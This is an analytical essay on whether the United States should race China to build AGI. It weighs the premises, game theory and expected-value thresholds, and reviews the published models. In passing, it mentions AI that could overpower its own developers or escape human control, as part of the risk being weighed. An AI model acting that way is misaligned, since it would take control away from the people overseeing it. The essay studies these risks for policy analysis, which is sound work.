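# Is racing China for AI dominance a rational strategy? How the answer depends on AI's power and China's hostility

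## What racing means and how the argument for it runs

Racing China for AI dominance means prioritizing speed in American AI development, and accepting some loss of safety, to build the most powerful systems before China does. Supporters expect the country that leads in AI to gain great power over the other, and they do not want that country to be China. Opponents answer that rushing makes an AI disaster more likely, and that such a disaster would harm both countries.

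The alternative to racing is restraint, which covers any policy that gives up some speed for safety, from slower development to a full pause. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, treat the choice as a trade-off between the advantage a country expects from moving first and the risks it perceives, including uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, and conflict between great powers.

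### Racing and ordinary competition

Countries often compete over technology without racing in this sense. A country that falls behind in electric cars or mobile networks loses sales and some influence, but it can buy the rival's products, copy them, or catch up ten years later. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that "there is no GDP race", because economies grow side by side with no finish line. An AI race has a finish line only if some level of AI would settle the contest. The usual candidate is AI that gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 term for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

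Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing when it makes decisions about frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, mainly to get there before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own developers, and it tries to slow its competitor's. *America's AI Action Plan*, the strategy that the Trump administration published in July 2025, reflects both priorities. It includes "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" at home and stricter enforcement of export controls on AI computing hardware.

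The plan also provides for investment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and in tests of what models can do, so racing is compatible with an interest in safety. But those who favor racing put speed first when the two conflict. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. According to Fortune (2026), he explained that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

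People who talk about an AI race often don't say what kind of contest they mean. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a forum essay that came out of work at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that for years the phrase could refer to a struggle for world domination or to "just another economic competition". The idea of a race for domination gained its current prominence only in 2024. Official language is still ambiguous. Trump officials wrote in the Action Plan's introduction, quoted by The Hill, that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. A country could lose that contest and carry on much as before. Trump later said "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests a contest that leaves the loser with little or nothing. Taking a large risk to come first makes far more sense if the loser would fall under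 the winner's power than if it would only have to adopt the winner's technical standards.

### The four premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a slightly stricter definition of AGI, which requires matching the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The exact threshold matters little to the argument, because countries could race to build any AI that would give them a decisive strategic advantage.

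They reconstruct the case for racing from four premises:

1. Developers can build AGI, or something about as powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage.
4. Some other country is already racing to AGI or is likely to do so.

The feasibility premise makes the argument urgent, since few governments would run serious risks today for a machine that might arrive in eighty years. In 2024 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026". *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was citing Anthropic's Mythos model as a step toward AGI.

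According to the argument for racing, AGI would lead to dominance through the economy. AGI could take over most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems working together could speed up research and growth and help a government make better decisions. The country's economic and technological superiority would then give it military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this whole chain holds. They also point out that if AI gives no one a decisive advantage, other nations can at least withstand the winner together and may eventually catch up, which makes losing the race much less terrible.

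The premise about who holds the advantage rests on a fear of what an authoritarian state would do with it. The most common worry is that China would use it to dominate the world permanently, abolish free elections and entrench totalitarian control. Even a rival with milder aims would be a grave threat with that much power.

The argument needs its last premise because the United States could take its time if China had no plan to build AGI quickly. Advocates of racing commonly claim, as Mateusz notes, that China would race whatever the United States did. If so, American restraint would win no restraint from China and would only give up the lead. Critics reply that an American race to AGI might itself provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat.

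### Further arguments for speed

Many supporters of racing grant that AGI could be very dangerous. They most often discuss loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways humans can no longer correct. Their usual answer is to solve the alignment problem first, which means learning how to make systems that act as their designers and users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum record three arguments that supporters add to the four premises, one of which directly concerns loss of control.

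That argument holds that progress in alignment depends on progress in AI. Researchers who study weak systems often cannot tell whether their results will apply to stronger ones, and strong systems can also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build a human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful systems, though it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. Google DeepMind has also emphasised that future AI could help human overseers. If knowledge of alignment can grow only as fast as AI's capabilities do, slowing down adds little safety, and racing is less dangerous than it seems. How much less dangerous depends on how closely the two are linked. Researchers who paused at one level of capability would still have all the existing systems to study, and more time to study them.

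A second argument for racing is that it could bring the benefits of powerful AI sooner. AI powerful enough to transform a country's standing could also raise growth, cure diseases and counteract ageing. This argument assumes that the AI is aligned and that its owners use it well. It would be a reason for speed even if the United States had no rival, so it cannot by itself explain why reaching such AI before China is worth a risk.

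Supporters also point to AI that speeds up AI research. Better systems would help build still better ones, in a loop called an intelligence explosion. If such a loop starts, AGI may be close, and a country that enters it a few months early may see its lead widen. This strengthens both the feasibility and dominance premises.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a separate case for speed, based on stability between states. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that the dangers stem largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another. A quicker arrival would shorten that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage says rapid development leads to corner-cutting that could end in accidents, misuse or war.

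Together, the four premises suggest that holding back is too risky for either country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a simple game in which only the order of the payoffs matters. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The United States then does better by racing whether China holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). This makes racing a dominant strategy, one that leaves a player better off whatever the other does. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and whether it fits the contest over AI is disputed.

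### Who holds the view

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did much to spread the argument with his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Dubach, who checked the essay's forecasts against events in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner more convincing on trends in computing and energy than on politics. Later in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

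Company heads made similar arguments. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to seek "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported the coalition. Altman warned the Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Companies can also use the same reasoning for narrower purposes. OpenAI, for example, has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would damage America's prospects against China.

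Politicians and technology executives appear together at the annual Hill and Valley Forum. Munis's report on the forum, *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (2026), identifies that enemy as China. In his keynote address there in March 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said, "We have to move at the speed that victory demands," and promised to "regulate only where we must", according to his office.

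The alliance came under strain that September, when Amodei published an essay on the 12th asking companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI's capabilities. Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with his concerns. Officials still supported racing. Asked about a slowdown the next day, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI, wins" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to Superville and Tang of the Associated Press (*Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Johnson opposed a moratorium the same day and warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Bessent had gone further a few days earlier, saying that if China won the AI race, "nothing else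 would matter" (quoted in Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

None of the three men rejected safety measures altogether. Trump said "we can put guardrails", and Johnson wanted "some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". In November Bessent announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence, in which the two governments are to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not commit to limiting the pace of development. Trump said in an interview that same week that he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Yeshiva World, *NO ILLUSIONS*). The official position in late 2026 is therefore to accept safeguards that let the United States keep its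 lead.

### Winning the race and gaining from it

Talk of the "free world" mixes the interest of the United States with the good of humanity, but the two require different arguments. Whether racing is a rational strategy for the United States is a question of national self-interest, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat it that way. By this standard, a country should race if racing serves that country. Harm to other countries matters only to the extent that it also affects Americans, while a catastrophe that ruined everyone would count in full. To show that the United States *morally* ought to race, on a view that counts everyone's welfare, a supporter must also show that an American victory would be much better for the world, perhaps by arguing that liberal democracies are less likely to abuse such power.

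Even by that narrower standard, the United States could beat China and still not gain from the race. Mateusz separates four claims that advocates tend to treat as one. The first is that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have that AI first. The third is that the United States can build it under present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment. The fourth and boldest is that racing remains America's best option even after its rivals have reacted. A person can accept the first three and still reject racing, because other countries respond. The United States built the atomic bomb first, but the Soviet Union then built its own arsenal, and the two spent decades in a nuclear standoff.

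An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose that if both sides showed restraint, the United States would end up with 70 points on a scale of national well-being and China with 60. After a damaging race, the United States would have 50 and China 20. Racing would widen the American lead from 10 points to 30 but leave the United States 20 points worse off.

Since nobody knows how a race would end, a government has to compare the expected values of its policies. A policy's expected value is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a safe American victory is worth 100 points, a catastrophe is worth minus 300, and restraint is certain to be worth 70. If racing has a 90 per cent chance of victory and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. Restraint is then the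 better choice, even though the United States would probably win the race. If the chance of victory were 95 per cent and the chance of catastrophe 5 per cent, racing would be worth 80 points and would be the better choice.

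## The basic calculation: when the expected gain exceeds the added risk

If the United States slows down, it may still beat China, may lose to it, or may suffer a catastrophe anyway. Racing can lead to the same outcomes, so to compare the two policies fairly, a government has to estimate how racing changes the probability of each. The simplest version of this calculation assumes that American choices don't affect how fast or how carefully China works. Advocates of racing often assume this too.

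### Three outcomes and their values

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that must each decide whether to halt work on superintelligence. The United States faces three possible outcomes. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss, in which China gets the decisive AI first and no disaster follows, is worth 1 − W. A catastrophe that ruins both sides is worth −C.

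W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0, Americans would do equally well whichever country won. If W is 1, the winner takes everything and a safe loss is worth 0. A value of 0 therefore means total defeat, and C measures how far catastrophe falls below that. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as human extinction would set C at 0. If C is 1, catastrophe is as far below total defeat as total defeat is below victory. Roussel and colleagues let C exceed 1 because the collapse of civilisation could far outweigh any strategic gain.

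The calculation also needs two probabilities. The catastrophe probability, r, is the chance that the contest ends in such a disaster. The win probability, p, is the chance that the United States comes first if there is no disaster. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country that starts a race may be overtaken by a rival, that war may break out, and that humans may lose control of AI. Being overtaken belongs in 1 − p, while war and loss of control belong in r and C.

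The expected value of a policy takes three steps:

1. If there is no catastrophe, the United States gets 1 with probability p and 1 − W with probability 1 − p. The average is p + (1 − p)(1 − W), which simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)W. In words, this is the value of winning minus the expected penalty for losing.
2. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − r, so this average counts only to that extent.
3. Catastrophe has probability r and value −C, so it adds −rC.

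The result is:

**Expected value = (1 − r)[1 − (1 − p)W] − rC**

The definition of catastrophe affects both r and C. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm. This definition includes disasters short of human extinction, so r is higher and C is lower than if only extinction counted. The calculation should therefore use the same definition for both estimates.

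### The threshold for racing

Let r₀ and p₀ be the probabilities under restraint, and r₁ and p₁ the probabilities under racing. Subtracting the expected value of restraint from that of racing gives:

**Gain from racing = W × [(1 − r₀)(1 − p₀) − (1 − r₁)(1 − p₁)] − (r₁ − r₀)(1 + C)**

The product (1 − r)(1 − p) is the probability of a safe loss, so the square bracket is the amount by which racing reduces the chance that China wins safely. Avoiding such a loss is worth W. The last term is the expected harm from the added risk of catastrophe. Racing raises the probability of catastrophe by r₁ − r₀, and a catastrophe instead of a win lowers the country's payoff from 1 to −C, a fall of 1 + C. Some of the added catastrophes would replace a safe loss rather than a win, so they would do slightly less harm. The bracket already accounts for this, because a higher r₁ also lowers the chance of a safe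 loss.

Racing is better than restraint when the gain is positive. Provided that racing does make a safe loss less likely, this means:

**W > (r₁ − r₀)(1 + C) ÷ [(1 − r₀)(1 − p₀) − (1 − r₁)(1 − p₁)]**

The case against racing depends on how much danger racing adds, not on how high the danger would be anyway. If catastrophe were 50 per cent likely under either policy, the numerator would be zero, and racing would be better for any positive W as long as it improved the odds of winning. A large American lead is not in itself an argument for racing, because if the United States would almost certainly win at a slower pace, racing could prevent very few losses.

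### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose racing raises America's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8 and the chance of catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.15.

| | Restraint | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe American win | 54% | 68% |
| Safe American loss | 36% | 17% |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 15% |

Racing cuts the chance of a safe loss by 19 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 points. With C at 1, the threshold is 0.05 × 2 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.53. Racing is therefore the better policy if a safe loss would deprive the United States of more than about 53 per cent of the value of a safe win.

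The threshold rises with C. It is 0.26 for someone who regards catastrophe as no worse than total defeat (C = 0), and 0.79 when C is 2. When C is above 2.8, the threshold exceeds 1, the highest value W can take, so racing is not justified on these odds however bad someone thinks a Chinese victory would be.

People who agree on all the probabilities can therefore still disagree about racing. An official who thinks Chinese dominance would destroy everything worth having may accept a 5-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe to prevent it, while someone who gives great weight to human survival may refuse.

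### How AI's power and China's hostility enter

The winner's advantage, W = d × h, is the product of two quantities that people often argue about separately. The conversion probability, d, is the chance that a lead in AI becomes lasting power over the loser. Hostility, h, is the share of the outcome's value that the United States would lose if China held such power. Americans lose little from a Chinese victory if the lead never turns into power, or if China gains that power but does them little harm.

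Each cell in the table is the expected gain from racing, as a fraction of the value of a safe win. C stays at 1, and the win probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.8. For powerful AI, d is 0.9 and racing raises r from 0.10 to 0.15, as before. For modest AI, d is 0.2 and racing raises r from 0.010 to 0.015. Comparing the two rows assumes a safe win is worth the same in both.

| | Hostile China (h = 0.9) | Less hostile China (h = 0.3) |
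|---|---|---|
| **Powerful AI (d = 0.9)** | W = 0.81, gain of 0.054 | W = 0.27, loss of 0.049 |
| **Modest AI (d = 0.2)** | W = 0.18, gain of 0.026 | W = 0.06, gain of 0.002 |

With powerful AI, whether to race depends on how hostile China is. Racing is the better choice if China would take nearly everything from the loser, but not if it would take much less. With modest AI, racing is slightly better at both levels of hostility, because it adds so little danger that even a small prize outweighs it.

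Those modest gains don't account for the losses racing causes. A country that races may spend public money on projects with poor returns, give up useful regulation, and damage its relations with China on other matters. If these losses came to 0.03, both gains in the modest row would disappear, and the gain against a hostile China with powerful AI would fall to 0.024.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives historical reasons to expect little from a race over ordinary technology. Computers hardly changed the balance of power, except perhaps briefly when Britain's wartime machines broke German codes, and every developed country now has computers. The exceptions are mostly wartime weapons, such as the atomic bomb, for which even a short lead was valuable. If AI is like computers, d is low and the modest row applies.

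### Why more powerful AI need not strengthen the case

With these inputs, greater AI power strengthens the case for racing only if h is above about 0.69, because moving from modest to powerful AI multiplies d by 4.5 but multiplies racing's added danger by ten. As power increases, the gain from racing rises from 0.026 to 0.054 in the left column of the table, but in the right column a gain of 0.002 becomes a loss of 0.049.

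The abilities that make AI worth racing for also make mistakes harder to survive. A system that could overpower a rival's armed forces could also overpower its own developers if they lost control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if governments believe AI will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, they have a reason to attack before a rival obtains it. A small group that seized control of such a system could use it for its own ends. Mateusz credits *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, with a general form of this argument, that the assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence also imply its main dangers.

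C may also rise with AI's power, because a stronger system can do more damage, but the table holds C at 1. If C were 2 for powerful AI, the expected gain from racing a hostile China would shrink from 0.054 to 0.004, and at 3 it would become a loss.

The danger may not grow faster than the prize, however. If the added risk from racing rose only in proportion to d, more powerful AI would make the gain or loss from racing larger, but it wouldn't turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. If researchers found a reliable way to align strong systems, AI could become more powerful with almost no added danger, and the case for racing would become much stronger.

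Mateusz points out that an AI system might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation without being able to shift world politics reliably in one country's favour. In the example, this would combine the low d of modest AI with the high risks of powerful AI, and racing would lose 0.066 even against a hostile China.

### Testing the inputs

Nobody knows the true values of d, h, p, r or C, so a single answer from the formula is of little use. Sensitivity analysis tests how much the answer depends on the inputs, commonly by changing one at a time until the preferred policy changes. The next table does this for the case most favourable to racing, with powerful AI and a hostile China.

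| Input | Value in the example | Racing stops being better when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability under racing (p₁) | 0.80 | below 0.72 |
| Catastrophe probability under racing (r₁) | 0.15 | above 0.18 |
| Cost of catastrophe (C) | 1 | above 2.1 |
| Hostility (h) | 0.9 | below 0.58 |
| Conversion probability (d) | 0.9 | below 0.58 |

The result is most sensitive to r₁. An error of 3 percentage points in r₁ would reverse the recommendation, and no available method can measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened that precisely. The result is less sensitive to h, since racing would still be the better choice if h were a third lower.

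Changing one input at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. Lowering p₁ from 0.80 to 0.75 or raising r₁ from 0.15 to 0.17 would each leave racing ahead by about 0.02. Making both changes would put it behind by about 0.02.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the one-at-a-time method to competition between companies. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Two forces make them go faster than they would under a rule binding them all. Each wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and each ignores most of the danger its speed creates for the others. In the main version, which assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90 per cent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing. With a 25 per cent chance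 of catastrophe at full speed, the share falls to 69 per cent.

Gan then changes the other inputs one by one. Removing the contest first closes most of the gap in every reported case, so that finding does not depend on one particular input value. The contest's share of the extra risk is less certain. Averaged over both orders of removing the two forces, it is 65 per cent in the main version and 44 per cent in the lower one. The model also stops working outside certain limits. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, for instance, no strength of competition can reproduce the racing speed that Gan assumes.

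### An early model with full distributions

In July 2024 a pseudonymous forum writer tried to settle whether to race with a Monte Carlo analysis. This method replaces each uncertain number with a range of possible values, draws from those ranges thousands of times, and averages the results. The writer had expected the calculation to favour holding back, but it favoured racing.

The model compares a scenario in which the United States races China with one in which it leaves AI development to China. In a third scenario, an international project builds transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes the world) without time pressure. The model assigns extinction a value of 0 and success by the international project an average value of 1.

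| Scenario | Average chance of existential catastrophe | Average value otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Race, United States first | 10% | 0.95 |
| Race, China first | 20% | 0.80 |
| China alone, no race | 15% | 0.85 |
| International project | 2% | 1.00 |

The author assigned a higher risk to China than to the United States because the alignment problem seemed to get less attention there, but expected China to take more care if it had no rival to beat. The author also assigned fairly high values to the outcomes after a Chinese victory, thinking that ordinary life in China was not especially bad for most people and that the winner's nationality might matter little in the very long run.

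The model determines who would win the race by drawing a date for each country. The American dates have a median of about 2037, and the Chinese dates follow the same distribution, shifted one year later. The value of the race depends on which country's date comes first.

Racing scored 0.754 on average, against 0.722 for leaving AI development to China. Much of this difference arose because racing added no danger in this model. The averages imply that the United States won about 53 per cent of the simulated races. The overall chance of catastrophe in a race was therefore about 0.53 × 10% + 0.47 × 20%, or 14.7 per cent, almost the same as the 15 per cent for China alone. Since racing also gave the United States roughly an even chance of winning, even a small preference for an American victory was enough to favour racing.

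The author supposed that the United States spends its effort on persuading China to join the international project, and that China builds the AI alone if persuasion fails. This policy scored 0.748 with a 10 per cent chance of success, just below racing, and 0.774 with a 20 per cent chance, above racing. The author concluded that such advocacy is better than racing if it succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time. However, the author tried only those two probabilities, and the model's averages imply a break-even point of about 13 per cent.

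Several inputs are now out of date, most clearly the forecast dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in the next update. The Automated Coder is an earlier stage than transformative AI, but Gan allows only 18 months at full speed from there to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Together these figures put such AI at about the end of 2029, many years before the 2037 median.

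The assumed one-year American lead is also too simple, because a country can be further ahead in computing power than in the quality of its models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China and that this ratio is growing. A reader of the 2024 analysis argued that if AI was close and the lead was large, the United States should use part of the lead to reduce risk. The author agreed that the result could reverse if AI arrived sooner and the lead was larger.

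### Objections to the model

One reader called the exercise false precision because the author had chosen so many of the numbers by hand, and thought ranking the outcomes from best to worst would be enough. The author replied that a ranking cannot settle the choice, since an expected value also needs probabilities. That reply is sound, but it makes the quality of the inputs more important, and readers criticized several of them.

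The model draws the American and Chinese dates for building AI independently. In some runs AI is easy to build for the United States and very hard for China, although both countries face the same technical problem. This gives each country a roughly even chance of coming first. A reader suggested setting China's date an average of one year after the American date, with a standard deviation of one year. The United States would then come first 84 per cent of the time, and racing would be worth about 0.82 on the model's averages. Persuasion would need a 38 per cent chance of success to match that. The author later linked the two dates and reported no noticeable change in the values, which can only be true if the gap between the dates still varied by many years. The objection therefore strengthens the case for racing if the American lead is reliable.

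**No slower American option.** In this model, China always builds the AI first if the United States does not race (p₀ = 0 in the notation above). Few supporters of restraint propose letting China build it first. Readers pointed out that a slower United States might still win, and the author agreed but did not know how to model it.

A rough calculation shows why the omission matters. Suppose slower development halves the risk that an American victory ends in catastrophe, from 10 to 5 per cent, and China behaves as it does in the race. The United States could then let its chance of coming first fall from 53 per cent to about 44 per cent and, on average, do no worse than by racing.

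The slower option has since become a serious proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that a slowdown would let safety work keep up, but opposes leaving the technology to authoritarian powers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland proposes an early pause and a serious attempt at an agreement with China. If that failed and China was determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Lifland doubts that the American lead alone could provide enough time, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

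The recommendation in the 2024 analysis depends heavily on its assumption of a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if China develops AI alone. If that figure were 11 per cent, racing would lose its advantage. One critic thought an unhurried China might well be safer than a racing United States, which would put the figure below 10 per cent. The critic had built a similar model, found that racing was bad, and had to "contort" the inputs to get the opposite answer.

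The author replied that the published figures were meant to represent a typical reader's views. The author's own estimates were much more pessimistic, at about 60 per cent overall, mostly from race scenarios, and 45 per cent without a race. With those figures, leaving the field to China would score higher in the same model, by about 0.47 to 0.35.

Later work has not settled on a figure for the risk. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent risk if the winner has raced and none if it has paused. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, while between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. Gan takes a risk of 75 per cent at full speed from an AI Futures Project scenario and treats it as the upper end of a range. In Gan's main version, a speed rule that applies to all the labs reduces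 it to 4.1 per cent. These figures imply very different values of r₁ − r₀, the quantity that matters most for the decision.

The difference could even be negative. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower, each of which can cause a global catastrophe. One form of restraint caps the risk the leader may take, and another makes its researchers work with an older AI model. If the follower is ignored, these rules cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent respectively. If the follower keeps racing, they raise the global chance from 80 per cent to 97 and 87 per cent, because the leader's own work becomes safer but the follower accounts for much more of the total danger. If restraint had this effect, racing would be both safer and more likely to win, and the threshold for W would fall below zero.

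Several readers thought the most serious omission was how each country would react to the other. If the United States slows down, China may slow down too or use the opportunity to catch up. The author regretted leaving this out and said it was hard to put into numbers. Another critic rejected the choice between racing and advocating an international project, arguing that the United States could do both by promising to compete until China joined. Without that threat, the critic argued, China would have less reason to cooperate.

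Even a small Chinese reaction to American restraint can change whether racing is rational. In the worked example with C at 1, the threshold for W was 0.53. If China responded to restraint by slowing down enough to raise p₀ from 0.6 to 0.7, the threshold would rise to 1, and racing could at best break even. If China sped up instead and p₀ fell to 0.5, the threshold would drop to 0.36.

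## What winning would be worth

The examples so far assumed a conversion probability, d, of 0.9 for powerful AI and 0.2 for modest AI. Much of the disagreement over racing is about which figure is closer to the truth. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence policy research group, says AGI's effect on US-China competition has received "comparatively less rigorous attention" than the prospect of AGI itself.

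For the American decision, d is the chance that a *Chinese* lead would become lasting power, because W measures how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one. Most arguments about d apply to both countries, but a few apply more to one than the other.

### Three routes from a lead to dominance

An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead in AI into a large one. This assumes that AI can do the hard parts of AI research, and that progress doesn't have to wait for new chips or slow experiments. It also assumes that each advance makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and that the rival can't quickly copy the results. Even then, the leading country would only have a better AI system, which it would still have to turn into power over others.

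Economic growth is one way to do that, since a much larger economy can build far more weapons. Industrial strength had this effect in the Second World War. At the peak of production, the Allies built more than 3.5 tanks and planes for every one the Axis countries built, according to Foreign Affairs (2023).

Growth takes time, however. Suppose two economies start equal and one grows by 3 per cent a year. If AI lets the other grow by 10 per cent, it will take about 19 years to become 3.5 times as large. At 30 per cent, it will take a little over five years. The growth route therefore requires either extraordinary growth or a rival that goes without comparable AI for a very long time.

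AI could also improve a country's weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks before it has much effect on the economy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warns that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) considers this more asserted than demonstrated. He asks whether such a lead would extend beyond benchmark tests, survive the other side's countermeasures and outlast the next model release. He says a lead would matter if it let China use AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

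Each route depends on several things happening, which limits d. Suppose a Chinese lead becomes lasting power only if the lead widens, China turns it into military strength, America's nuclear weapons fail to protect it, and the advantage lasts. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, d is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. In the earlier example with powerful AI and a hostile China, racing stopped being the better policy when d fell below 0.58. For d to reach 0.58, the four steps' chances would need to average about 87 per cent.

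Multiplying probabilities this way can also make d look too small. Very fast progress in AI could make all four steps likely at once, so a person who expects it should give each step a high probability. A country may also have more than one route to dominance. Two independent routes, each with a 40 per cent chance of success, would together give it a 64 per cent chance.

### The case for a large d

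Supporters of racing put the most weight on AI's ability to speed up AI research. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) contrasts AI with Cold War missiles. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by producing more. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the military technology company Anduril, who says of AI that "if you've fallen behind, it's impossible for you to ever catch up".

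A leader's advantage in AI capability could grow even if its lead in time stays the same. In a simple model where a follower makes the same progress as the leader six months later, the gap between them is whatever the leader has achieved in the past six months. If the leader's AI advances by one level of capability every two months, the gap is three levels. If AI speeds up research until a new level arrives every 12 days, the gap grows to about 15 levels.

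The model doesn't support Brose's stronger claim that a lost lead is gone forever, because the follower still reaches every level six months after the leader. The leader would gain lasting power only if it used those months to stop the follower, or if progress depended on something the follower could never obtain.

There is strong evidence that this feedback has begun in programming. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, although four years earlier they could hardly write one coherent line. But programming is only part of research, and the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast, research becomes 5.3 times as fast.

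How much of the remaining work AI can do is harder to establish. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, the kind most tests of AI research ability use. They see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended ones. In their own project, AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. One round of rejections does not show how long people will remain necessary, and a large d requires only that AI take over this work before the contest is decided.

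Feedback could also run into diminishing returns. If each advance takes much more computing power and data than the last, the leader slows down and the follower closes the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and a co-author for this view, but they also give the reply that better AI may find more efficient ways of training AI, and that those improvements may not face the same limits. A large lead could follow, unless efficiency gains also became harder to find.

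They also object that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only while it controls its AI, and that very fast progress makes loss of control more likely. This objection applies even if an intelligence explosion is likely. Bauschard finds a similar tension in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey China. The formula already counts loss of control in the catastrophe probability, r, so also lowering d for this reason would count the same danger twice.

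### How far ahead a country would have to be

People who argue for racing usually assume that, at some level of capability, AI gives its owner dominance over everyone with weaker AI, including a rival only one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a level exists. They suggest that AI at level 30 might allow a country to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Similarly, armies with rifles had an overwhelming advantage over armies with spears, but not over armies with slightly older rifles.

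On this view, coming first is worth little unless the gap is large, and a trailing country can keep it small in several ways, including theft, copying and sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore reduce the payoff for racing alone in their simple game from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, so a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. They call their considerations inconclusive and lower the expected benefits only "modestly".

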